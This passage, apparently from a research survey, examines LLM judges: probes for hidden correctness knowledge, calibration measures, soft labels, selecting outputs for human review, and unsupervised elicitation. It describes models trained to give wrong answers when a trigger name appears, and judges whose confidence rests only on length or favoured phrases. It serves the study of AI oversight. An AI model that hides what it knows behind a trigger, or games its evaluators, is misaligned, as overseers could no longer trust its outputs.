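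Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested cases in which correctness and the model's own judgment conflicted. When the model was confident and wrong, probes trained on correctness labels often followed its judgment, scoring a wrong answer it endorsed above a right answer it rejected. Lu also warns that transfer to other tasks does not show that a probe detects correctness, since a signal of the model's own judgment may transfer too.

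For the experiment with Bob, Mallen and colleagues created a different kind of conflict by building 12 datasets, each with correct labels and systematically wrong ones. In the addition dataset, for example, a sum counts as correct under the wrong rule only if its first digit is one too high. They trained eight base models on each dataset, producing 96 models that answer correctly when the prompt mentions "Alice" and follow the wrong rule when it mentions "Bob".

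The researchers then trained probes only on prompts with Alice, where the correct answer and the model's output nearly always agree, and tested them on prompts with Bob, where the two often differ. The best method, a supervised probe on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between tracking Bob's answers and tracking the correct ones. Trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones, it still recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 against a ceiling of 0.87. Probes on the middle layers usually followed the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes followed the output. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) reused the design to study recurrent networks, an alternative to the architecture behind most language models.

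This is good evidence that a model can retain a correct answer that its output contradicts. But the training method may have made the answer easier to find. Mallen and colleagues mostly adjusted a small set of added weights. When they instead retrained all the weights, the best probe's recovery on hard questions fell from 76% to 69% in the models they compared.

The results for Bob and Lu's results are compatible because the models were wrong for different reasons. The models that answered wrongly for Bob had also learned to give correct answers for Alice, so they had the information a probe would need. In Lu's cases, the model's own judgment was wrong, and it may never have had the information needed to correct it. A polished answer may likewise lead a judge to overlook an error it could have recognized, or the judge may be unable to tell which of two solutions is right. A probe can recover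 hidden knowledge only in the first case. This could help explain why Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes gained so much on the polished but worse answers of adversarial LLMBar and so little on the hard problems of JudgeBench.

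## Calibration studies of judges' confidence

Researchers can also compare a judge's confidence with its accuracy. A judge is *calibrated* if about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. The confidence can come from the verdict probability, from a number the judge writes when asked (its *stated confidence*), or from a probe that uses the judge's hidden states to predict whether the verdict is right.

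### Measuring calibration

The most common measure sorts $n$ verdicts into bins by confidence. For each bin $B_m$, it compares the average confidence with the share of verdicts that are right. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It averages the squared difference between each confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

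$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts. It is 95% confident in 60 of them and gets 45 right (75%). It is 60% confident in the other 40 and gets 24 right (60%). Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.20 in the first group and matches it in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12. The Brier score is 0.233, slightly better than the 0.25 that a judge would get by always saying 50%.

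This judge was right 69 times in all. If it had reported 69% confidence every time, its ECE would be zero and its Brier score 0.214. Both scores are better than its actual ones, but its confidence would no longer help anyone decide which verdicts to trust. AUROC, which measures that ability, would fall from 0.58 to 0.50, the level of guessing. Replacing the original judge's 95% with 75% would instead bring its ECE to zero and its Brier score to 0.209 without changing its AUROC. A judge can therefore be well calibrated without its confidence being useful, and vice versa.

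### Early results on models' own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, mostly before any training on human preferences. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' probabilities for the letters were well calibrated across a wide range of tasks. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

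The format mattered a great deal. Replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration. The researchers also think that a model has to see the options before choosing, because otherwise surface form competition would distort the probabilities.

They then had the models answer open questions and asked them whether a proposed answer was true. The probability of "True", which they call P(True), is a verdict probability for a single answer. The models could not tell their own text from text supplied by someone else, so the result is relevant to judging in general. P(True) was well calibrated when the prompt included examples and less so without them. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC, which suggests that they taught the models more about using the scale than about spotting errors.

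Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before seeing any answer, whether they would answer a question correctly. A model trained to do this on trivia questions could partly predict which mathematics and coding questions it would get right, but its probabilities on those new tasks were poorly calibrated.

Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference training, initially looked miscalibrated. Dividing their logits by a constant, called a *temperature*, largely corrected this on several tests. For example, a temperature of 3 reduces log-odds of 4.6 to 1.5, which lowers a confidence of 99% to 82%. When there are two options, this rescaling changes neither the verdict nor the ranking of verdicts by confidence. On those tests, the training seems to have exaggerated the models' confidence but preserved much of the information in it.

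### Verdict probabilities and stated confidence

Recent judges have the same problem, often severely. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared two kinds of confidence on 490 pairs of chatbot answers. One was the verdict probability, and the other was the probability the judge gave when asked how likely answer A was to be better than answer B. The table groups the pairs by the probability of A and shows how often A had the higher reference score.

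| Probability of A | Average verdict probability | A was better | Average stated probability | A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.03 | 31% | 0.17 | 12% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.31 | 57% | 0.29 | 41% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.50 | 38% | 0.43 | 53% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 36% | 0.69 | 46% |
| 0.8–1 | 0.98 | 61% | 0.88 | 76% |

When the verdict probability of A averaged 0.98, A was better only 61% of the time. The average error across the five rows was 0.27 for verdict probabilities and 0.12 for stated ones. These averages count every row equally, although most verdict probabilities fell in the top and bottom rows. Weighting each row by its number of pairs, as expected calibration error (ECE) does, would probably increase the error for verdict probabilities.

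The stated probabilities are far from perfectly calibrated. Answer A was better less often when the judge gave it a 0.69 chance of being better than when the judge gave it a 0.43 chance, though some of this may be noise because there were so few pairs. In a separate test, Landesberg asked a judge for 95% confidence intervals around its scores, and only 74% of them contained the reference score.

Landesberg's explanation is that a model told to output just "A" or "B" becomes very confident in its choice, while a request for a probability makes it account for its uncertainty. Position bias could add to the overconfidence, since a judge that favors one slot will be confident in whichever answer appears there.

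In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) measured the stated confidence of 14 models on JudgeBench. They also asked each model for a verdict ten times and used the share of the most common verdict as its confidence. For eight of the models, they could also compute verdict probabilities. The table gives the ECE for those eight, with the accuracy from the run that used verdict probabilities.

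| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, ten verdicts | ECE, verdict probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55% | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48% | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 28% | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
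| Mistral-Nemo | 23% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated than the verdict probability in six of the eight models, which agrees with Landesberg's result. Asking a judge ten times helped little, because it can make the same mistake each time.

Adding a judge's accuracy to its ECE gives its average confidence if nearly all of the error came from overconfidence. For the verdict probabilities of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3, the sum is 98–99%, although the judges were right 63%, 55% and 48% of the time, respectively. On that assumption, the judges' average confidence hardly varied with their accuracy. GPT-4.1's Brier score was 0.35, so a user who wanted a probability would have done better to assume 50% every time, which scores 0.25.

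Some of this measured overconfidence may come from the scoring. An accuracy of 23% would be strange for a choice between two answers unless the scoring followed JudgeBench's usual rule, which counts a verdict as wrong if it changes when the answers are swapped. Under that rule, a judge that guessed independently in each order and reported 50% confidence would be right on 25% of pairs and have an ECE of 0.25. The weaker models' figures therefore probably reflect position bias and inconsistency as well as overconfidence.

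Tian and colleagues improved calibration by giving one model the verdicts and explanations of several others and asking it for a final decision. With Qwen3-235B in this role, accuracy rose from 77% to 86% and ECE fell from 0.12 to 0.06. Its average confidence also rose, from about 89% to about 93%, so the improvement in calibration came from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. GPT-4o did not benefit from the other models' explanations. Its accuracy stayed at 50% and its ECE rose from 0.39 to 0.44.

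### Confidence from a probe

In *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a judge's verdict is right, unlike the probes described earlier, which predict which answer is better. The probe reads the last token's hidden state at a middle layer, and the researchers fitted it to 4,000 verdicts by minimizing the Brier score. The judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, and the researchers prompted them to include any doubts. The probe could therefore pick up on hedging in the text as well as on information that isn't in the text.

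On new pairs from the datasets that supplied the training examples, the probes were clearly better calibrated than stated confidence. For pairs with a correct answer, their ECE ranged from 0.02 to 0.08 across six judges, compared with 0.07 to 0.21 for stated confidence. The table shows results on two benchmarks that were not used to train the probes. The J1 models are versions of Llama and Qwen with extra training as judges.

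| Judge | JudgeBench accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | RewardBench accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 55% | 0.188 | 0.119 | 74% | 0.038 | 0.145 |
| Llama 70B | 64% | 0.145 | 0.077 | 89% | 0.045 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | 80% | 0.107 | 0.059 | 94% | 0.027 | 0.106 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 55% | 0.263 | 0.135 | 84% | 0.007 | 0.190 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 67% | 0.155 | 0.074 | 94% | 0.078 | 0.140 |
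| J1 Qwen 32B | 78% | 0.113 | 0.048 | 94% | 0.043 | 0.128 |

For all six judges, the probes outperformed the judges' stated confidence on JudgeBench but did worse than it on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to difficulty. The judges state high confidence on everything, and RewardBench is easy enough that they are right often enough to justify that confidence.

J1 Llama 8B is the clearest case. Its near-perfect ECE of 0.007 on RewardBench means that its stated confidence averaged about 84%, the same as its accuracy. On JudgeBench its accuracy fell to 55%, but if the calibration error was all overconfidence, its confidence still averaged about 81%. Testing on RewardBench alone would have made this judge look very well calibrated, even though its confidence barely fell on harder pairs.

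The probes were underconfident instead. They were trained on harder data, on which J1 Llama 8B was right about 60% of the time. If the error of J1 Llama 8B's probe on RewardBench was all underconfidence, it predicted a success rate of about 65% there, when the actual rate was 84%. The lower success rates in the training data also seem to have pulled down the other probes' predictions, though most were affected less. JudgeBench was an easier test of transfer in this respect, because the judges' average accuracy there (67%) was close to the success rates in the probes' training data.

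The training objective also affected calibration. When the researchers fitted the Llama 70B probe with the more common cross-entropy loss instead of the Brier score, its ECE improved from 0.120 to 0.065 on RewardBench but worsened from 0.062 to 0.218 on JudgeBench. The judge and its hidden states were the same in both cases. A probe's calibration therefore depends partly on how researchers fit it, and is weaker evidence of what the judge knows than it seems.

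AUROC is more informative here because rescaling the confidence scores does not change it. Across seven judges on JudgeBench, the average AUROC was 0.616 for the probes and 0.604 for stated confidence, so the probes were much better calibrated but hardly better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. For Llama 8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. A measure based on the largest token probabilities averaged 0.53, though these judges had already reasoned at length, which tends to make later tokens more predictable.

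Hidden states sometimes contain much more information about whether an answer is correct than the output shows. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, studied models answering exam questions, not judging other answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the chosen option predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.809, and a classifier that read hidden states got 0.811. With Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.650 and 0.829. On open trivia questions, a probe beat P(True) in all four models they tested, for example by 0.877 to 0.771 with Llama. As in the earlier comparisons, some of this advantage may come from the probes' training labels.

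### Fitting a judge's scores to human votes

Another approach keeps the judge's output and corrects its scale. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, had eight open judges score both answers in a pair from 1 to 10 on six criteria, in both orders. They averaged the differences into a single score gap $s$ and turned it into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta s}}$$

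The constant $\beta$ works like the temperature that Kadavath and colleagues used. The researchers chose it to match human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The judges agreed with people 53% of the time when the gap was very small and 85% when it was above four points, so the gap does help predict agreement.

With $\beta=1$, a four-point gap would mean 98% confidence. For Qwen3-32B, the best fit was $\beta=0.5$, which lowers this to 88%. Fitting reduced the judge's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03. After fitting, ECE was below 0.06 for seven of the eight judges. Qwen3.5-27B remained about ten points overconfident.

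Kargi and Salinas fitted this calibration only to pairs for which the person picked a winner, leaving out the roughly 40% that were declared ties. Counting ties as 50% roughly halved $\beta$, so a four-point gap from Qwen3-32B would mean about 75%. Which figure is right depends on whether a tie counts as a disagreement.

The fitted probabilities also made model ratings more accurate. The researchers compared ratings based on judges' verdicts with ratings based on human votes. They used the Elo scale, on which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. When each verdict counted as a plain win, loss or tie, the average error was 45.9 points. With the fitted probabilities, it fell to 17.9. But when the researchers ignored the size of the gap and gave every winner a probability of 0.75, the average error was 17.5, compared with 17.8 for the fitted probabilities in the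 same test. They chose 0.75 after seeing the results, so that small difference means little. Nearly all the improvement seems to have come from making the verdicts less confident overall, rather than from identifying the doubtful ones.

The fit can also fail on new material. On a set of French conversations, Qwen3-32B reversed its preferred answer in 46.8% of comparisons when the order of the answers changed, and its score gaps had almost no relation to human votes. The best $\beta$ dropped to 0.13, which turns a four-point gap into 63% confidence, and the ECE was still 0.10. Qwen3.5-27B had similar problems, while the other five judges tested in French had ECEs between 0.03 and 0.06.

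If the judge shares voters' taste for long answers, fitting $\beta$ will only make its confidence an accurate forecast of that taste.

### Differences between prompts and within them

Rescaling a judge's scores with a single positive $\beta$ cannot change which of two answers the judge prefers. Neither can any other correction that keeps the scores in the same order, so calibrating a judge in these ways cannot fix a wrong ranking.

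Landesberg shows how an ordinary measure of agreement can hide such errors. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, one at a time, from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all the answers, but 0.27 after each prompt's average was subtracted to leave only the differences between answers to the same prompt.

Some prompts get better answers than others, and this can raise a judge's agreement with the reference scores. Suppose every model answers a recipe request well and a hard proof badly. A judge that scores all the recipes around 90 and all the proofs around 50 will agree well with the reference scores, even if it cannot tell which of the four proofs is best. In this dataset, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores.

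Choosing the answer with the highest score achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect choice would have achieved. When Landesberg recalibrated the scores of five judges, the overall correlation rose by 23% on average, but the gain from choosing this way fell by only 0.3 percentage points. A newer judge, GPT-5.2, did much better on a sample of 500 prompts, with correlations of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts.

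GPT-5 could often pick the better of two answers even when it had given them the same score. It used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied. When Landesberg had it directly compare the answers in 3,662 tied pairs whose reference scores differed, it almost always picked a winner, and it was right 78.5% of the time. But when Landesberg had it compare every pair among four answers to each of 40 prompts, the comparisons led to slightly worse choices than the scores did.

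### A calibrated judge that has read nothing

Like the fluency-only judge described earlier, a judge that only counts words can be perfectly calibrated. If the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, the judge achieves this by always giving that answer a probability of 0.70. Its Brier score is then 0.21, much better than GPT-4.1's on JudgeBench.

This judge is easy to detect because its constant confidence of 0.70 gives an AUROC of 0.50. A judge whose confidence depends on the difference in length is harder to detect. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs when it is a little longer and in 80% when it is much longer, with half the pairs in each group. A judge that always picks the longer answer, with confidence 0.60 in the first group and 0.80 in the second, is perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC is 0.62, about the same as the average for the probes on JudgeBench. So even a judge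 that is well calibrated and has some ability to flag its own errors may be using only length.

The difference shows on pairs where the longer answer wins only 20% of the time. The judge that always gives a confidence of 0.70 is right on 20% of these pairs, so its ECE is 0.50. A second judge might read the answers, identify the better one with certainty in half of the pairs, and use the length rule in the rest. It would also be perfectly calibrated on the original pairs, but its ECE on the new ones would be 0.25. The size of the error roughly indicates how much the confidence depended on length.

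Calibration is therefore evidence of what a judge knows only if it holds when the surface features change. The judge must also have some ability to separate right verdicts from wrong ones, because a judge that guesses at random and always reports 50% confidence is calibrated on any set of pairs.

None of the calibration figures above come from a test that reversed only the link between length and quality. RewardBench includes the adversarial LLMBar pairs, in which the shorter answer is usually better, but its overall ECE mixes them with many easier pairs. The test on French conversations changed the language, and five of seven judges passed it after a new fit, but people's preference for longer answers may well be the same in French.

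JudgeBench comes closest to ruling out length as an explanation, because length barely predicts which of its answers is correct. The two Qwen judges' probes had an ECE of about 0.05 and an AUROC of about 0.70 there. These results are hard to attribute to length, so they are fair evidence that the probes' confidence reflects something about correctness. The judges' stated confidence had almost the same AUROC, so most of that information was already in what they wrote. The Llama 8B probe, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.52, gives no such evidence.

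## Using these signals to oversee AI systems

Developers use judges' verdicts and probabilities to label training data and to choose which outputs people should review. They may also need to rely on a judge, or on a probe that reads its hidden states, when people cannot check the answers.

### Verdict probabilities as training labels

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless using labels from a language model instead of people. A feedback model read a conversation, two replies marked (A) and (B), and a written principle for choosing between them, such as preferring the less harmful reply. The researchers used the verdict probability as a *soft label*, so a probability of 0.7 for A gave a label of 0.7, whereas a *hard label* would have been 1.

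They used 182,831 of these comparisons, along with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, to train a *preference model*, which gives each reply a score. In such models, the difference between two replies' scores is usually the log-odds that the first is better, and training moves the corresponding probability toward the label. With a soft label of 0.7, the target difference is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. With a hard label of 1, training keeps pushing the difference higher, because no finite difference gives a probability of exactly 1. They then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to write replies that the preference model scored highly. Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as more harmless than assistants trained only on human feedback.

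In *Constitutional AI*, soft labels led to much better assistants than hard ones, which the researchers attributed to fairly good calibration. But when the feedback model reasoned before its verdict, nearly all its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, as Wang and colleagues later found with GPT-4o. Limiting them to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and limiting them to between 40% and 60% helped more. The tighter limits turn nearly every label into 40% or 60%, which shows which reply won but almost nothing about the margin. Kargi and Salinas had a similar result when they gave every winner a probability of 0.75. Although the comparisons in *Constitutional AI* were informal, they suggest that after the feedback model reasoned in writing, only its choice of reply was useful, not its confidence.

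Later methods dropped the separate feedback model. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes several that reward a model for being confident in its own answers, or for giving the answer it reaches most often over many attempts. Mukherjee and Sitaram showed that a probe can also supply the labels.

### How training amplifies a leaning

Suppose someone flips 20% of a set of correct labels at random. The labels are still correct for 80% of comparisons of every kind, so a model trained on enough of them can learn to score the better answer higher every time, which would make it more accurate than its labels.

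Now suppose the labels come from a judge that always picks the longer answer, and the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs. These labels are just as accurate, but all their errors are on pairs where the shorter answer is better. A model trained on them learns to prefer longer answers, and more labels from the same judge won't correct this preference.

Reinforcement learning can turn even a slight leaning into a strong habit. Imagine a feedback model that gives a reply with a comforting stock phrase a probability of 55% against an equally good reply without it. The preference model learns to add ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, to the score of any reply with the phrase. An assistant trained only to maximize the score would then use the phrase every time. Developers usually also penalize the assistant for moving away from its original behavior. If the penalty has strength $\beta$, the ideal result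 of training is

$$\text{new odds of the phrase}=\text{old odds}\times e^{0.20/\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.1$, a phrase that appeared in 10% of replies would appear in 45%. With $\beta=0.05$, it would appear in 86%.

Something like this may have happened in *Constitutional AI*. Assistants trained for too long became overly harsh, or told most users who sent harmful prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers attribute this to over-training and did not test whether the feedback model favored such phrases.

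Rewarding a model's most common answer can also amplify its errors. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 60% of attempts and another in 40%, and gives the same wrong answer to a question whenever it errs. If the training succeeds completely, the model will always get the first question right and the second wrong. Its average accuracy is still 50%, but its answers are now consistent.

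### Choosing outputs for human review

Reviewers can correct a judge's mistakes, but they usually have time to check only a small share of the outputs. Gulati and Wunder therefore ranked the answers separately by the judge's verdict probability and by the probe's score, then compared how many errors reviewers would catch by checking the lowest-scoring 5% in each ranking.

They use two measures. *Recall*, $R$, is the share of all wrong answers that reviewers see. *Residual risk*, $\rho$, is the share of wrong answers among those released without review. If $\pi$ is the share of all answers that are wrong and $b$ is the share reviewed, then

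$$\rho=\pi\,\frac{1-R}{1-b}$$

Out of $N$ answers, $\pi N$ are wrong, and reviewers miss $(1-R)\pi N$ of these. They release $(1-b)N$ answers without reading them. Dividing the number of missed errors by the number of answers released unread gives the formula.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 answers are wrong and people review 500. With a recall of 22.6%, they catch 226 errors, which leaves 774 among the 9,500 answers released without review, or 8.1%. Raising recall to 30% leaves 700, or 7.4%. Choosing the 500 at random would leave the error rate at about 10%, and a perfect score, which would select only wrong answers, would lower it to 5.3%.

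The table shows results for three open models. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH contains harder ones. The fourth column gives the recall of a perfect score, which is $b/\pi$ when there are more errors than reviewers can check.

| Model | Dataset | Wrong answers | Highest possible recall | Recall, verdict probability | Recall, probe | Drop in residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
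| Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K | 6.1% | 82% | 26.3% | 48.7% | 1.44 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 8.1% | 62% | 30.8% | 40.2% | 0.80 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 17.8% | 28% | 12.0% | 22.7% | 2.01 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | MATH | 18.4% | 27% | 20.0% | 25.4% | 1.06 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 27.0% | 19% | 15.7% | 17.0% | 0.38 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 49.4% | 10% | 8.0% | 10.1% | 1.08 points |

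The probe caught more errors in all six cases, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. Some of the gains were small because little improvement was possible. Llama got nearly half of the MATH problems wrong, so reviewing 5% of its answers could catch only about 10% of its errors. Almost every answer the probe selected there was wrong, compared with about 79% of those selected by verdict probability.

AUROC can hide such differences. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the verdict probability had a slightly higher AUROC than the probe (0.873 versus 0.858), yet the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given error rate, AUROC depends only on recall averaged over every possible review budget, so a team that can check only one answer in twenty learns little from it. On GSM8K, the probe's lead grew with larger budgets for Llama but shrank toward zero for Gemma and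 Qwen.

When an answer is doubtful, a program can have the model solve the problem again instead of sending the answer to a person. For Llama on GSM8K, taking a majority vote over five new attempts at every problem raised accuracy from 82.5% to 89.5%, although it turned 28 correct answers into wrong ones. When the program could rerun only 10% of the problems, choosing them by probe gained 2.2 points more than choosing at random, and choosing them by verdict probability gained about 1 point more than random. For Gemma, the probe and the verdict probability did equally well. A score that finds wrong answers is not ideal for choosing which problems to rerun, because the model may repeat the mistake.

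The probes needed thousands of labeled answers from the same model and task. When Gulati and Wunder applied each probe to the other dataset, its AUROC was 0.04 to 0.27 lower than that of a probe trained on that dataset. The verdict probability, which needs no labels, beat the transferred probe in five of six cases. The datasets also differed in number format and maximum solution length, so the change in problems may not explain the whole drop in AUROC.

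Controlling for surface features can make a probe's results more convincing on one dataset but make the probe less reliable on another. It made transfer from GSM8K to MATH worse. For Llama, the ordinary probe's AUROC fell from 0.865 to 0.595, while that of a probe with surface features removed fell to 0.448, below chance. The control used GSM8K to estimate how features such as length affect the hidden states, then subtracted that estimated effect on MATH. If the effect is different on MATH, the subtraction adds a new error.

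### Labels for answers that people cannot check

Researchers fit and test probes and calibration corrections using answer keys and human votes, so the good results apply only where people could judge the answers. The same methods might fail on a long proof or a research plan that no reviewer fully understands.

Testing on human labels can even favor the wrong probe. Suppose 10% of the proofs in a dataset contain a subtle flaw that reviewers always miss, and the reviewers label the rest correctly. A probe that copies the reviewers' judgment scores 100%, while a probe that judges every proof correctly scores 90%. A developer who picks the higher-scoring probe will get the one that misses the flaw. If that probe gives near-certain probabilities, it will also look almost perfectly calibrated.

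One way around this is to label only easy cases and hope that the probe also works on hard ones. Mallen and colleagues found that this worked fairly well in their experiment with Bob, but they could tell only because they knew the answers to the hard questions.

### Labels from a model's own consistency

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to do without outside labels altogether. Their method, *internal coherence maximization*, looks for the set of labels that a pretrained model finds most coherent. It scores a set of labels $D$ by

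$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{all other labeled examples})-I(D)$$

The sum measures how well the model predicts the label $y_i$ of each example $x_i$ from the other labeled examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as labeling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

In one illustration, the model must label as true or false "honesty is more harmless than lying", "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", and the reverse of each. Four possible labelings avoid contradictions. The model can most easily predict the labels from one another when honesty and correct code are both labeled the more harmless option, because a single idea of harmlessness then explains all the labels.

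Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so the search starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labeled examples, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if $U$ rises and sometimes if $U$ falls, though it accepts falls less often as the search continues.

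Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them for accuracy with models trained on other labels. The reference labels are correct answers, except in Alpaca, where each label comes from one human annotator.

| Task | Coherence labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA: is this claim true? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
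| Alpaca: which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Blogs: which post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

The Alpaca test used the majority vote of four people as its standard, so beating one annotator's labels there does not mean surpassing human judgment. The blog task comes closer to showing that, because a method with no labels drew out information that the human judges could not provide. People guessed a blogger's gender correctly only 60% of the time, but the bloggers had reported their gender, so the researchers could check the answers.

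The researchers also used a version of their method to label 5,000 pairs of replies for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train the assistant. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another reward model, so they reflect any biases that model has.

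Wen and colleagues also designed a task to make the method fail. They asked which of two poems was better and counted the one that mentioned the sun as correct. The method did no better than chance, because the model doesn't consider a poem better for mentioning the sun. The method can find standards the model already has, so it cannot discover what a particular developer wants. The researchers therefore expect people to keep writing the principles, as in *Constitutional AI*, and to check how the model interprets them.

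In another test, they randomly corrupted correct labels until these were only as accurate as the coherence labels. The coherence labels always gave better results. This seems to conflict with the idea that random errors do less harm than systematic ones, but the test used the labels as examples in a prompt, where there are too few for random errors to average out. The model's own labeling errors also probably fall on questions it would get wrong anyway, so they do little additional damage. By the same reasoning, the method can't correct those errors.

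### How much of the gain needs coherence

Much simpler methods achieve most of the same improvement. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, reports that putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt was enough alone to recover 53–93% of the gap between accuracy without examples and accuracy with many correctly labeled ones. Four such examples raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA.

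Random labels cannot teach a model which answers are right, so the examples must have made the task clearer or reduced a bias toward one label. The original verdicts therefore understated the model's knowledge. This is some of the most direct evidence for latent knowledge, and it requires no probe.

A second method feeds the model's own predictions back as examples and removes contradictions after each round. It recovered 83–100% of the gap. But when Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training data for GSM8K and Alpaca from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, fine-tuning on correct labels gained around 10 points, while their unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing. They think training on large sets teaches a model new things as well as drawing out what it already knows. They did not run the coherence method on the larger sets.

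They also had trouble reproducing that method. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had labeled all 256 examples. They could see the drop only because they had the correct labels, and a developer without those labels would not have known when to stop.

Another problem with the TruthfulQA result is that its consistency rule relies on the correct labels. The rule requires answers that are actually all true or all false to receive the same label. One question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and the wrong answers include London and Saint Petersburg. If a model rejects London because it is a capital, the rule forces it to reject Saint Petersburg too. The 90.9% in the table is therefore probably too high.

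*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why these methods work. It argues that pretraining supplies the missing supervision, so the process is semi-supervised even though the search uses no labels. The paper proves that, within a certain class of methods, favoring labels that are coherent under a pretrained model optimizes a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. The theory also suggests a limit, because pretraining text contains widely shared human mistakes, and those can be coherent too. Shrivastava and colleagues likewise see no strong reason to expect their methods to reveal superhuman knowledge when people hold a consistent false belief.

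### When truth is not the most prominent feature

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested such methods under less favorable conditions in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Their tests covered unsupervised probes and the method that feeds predictions back as examples, but not the coherence method.

The researchers first added a distraction to GSM8K prompts by mentioning a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the methods follow whatever is most prominent to the model, and that a person's opinion is more prominent than punctuation.

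They found the same problem with political statements from a fact-checking website. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's predictions matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues had raised this objection to unsupervised probes, and these results confirm it for a wider range of methods and on more realistic data.

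The second challenge was unbalanced data, since a developer looking for malicious code will have mostly harmless examples. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, none of the methods that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 at telling malicious computer commands from safe ones. A probe trained on an unrelated, easier task, labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B. With Llama 3.1 8B, the same approach reached only 0.67, and a developer could not have told from the training on numbers which result to expect.

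Finally, the researchers mixed mathematics with political opinions, which have no correct answer. A good method would score the opinions near the middle of the scale, but these methods scored them about as far from the middle as the mathematics, even when they ranked the mathematical solutions well.

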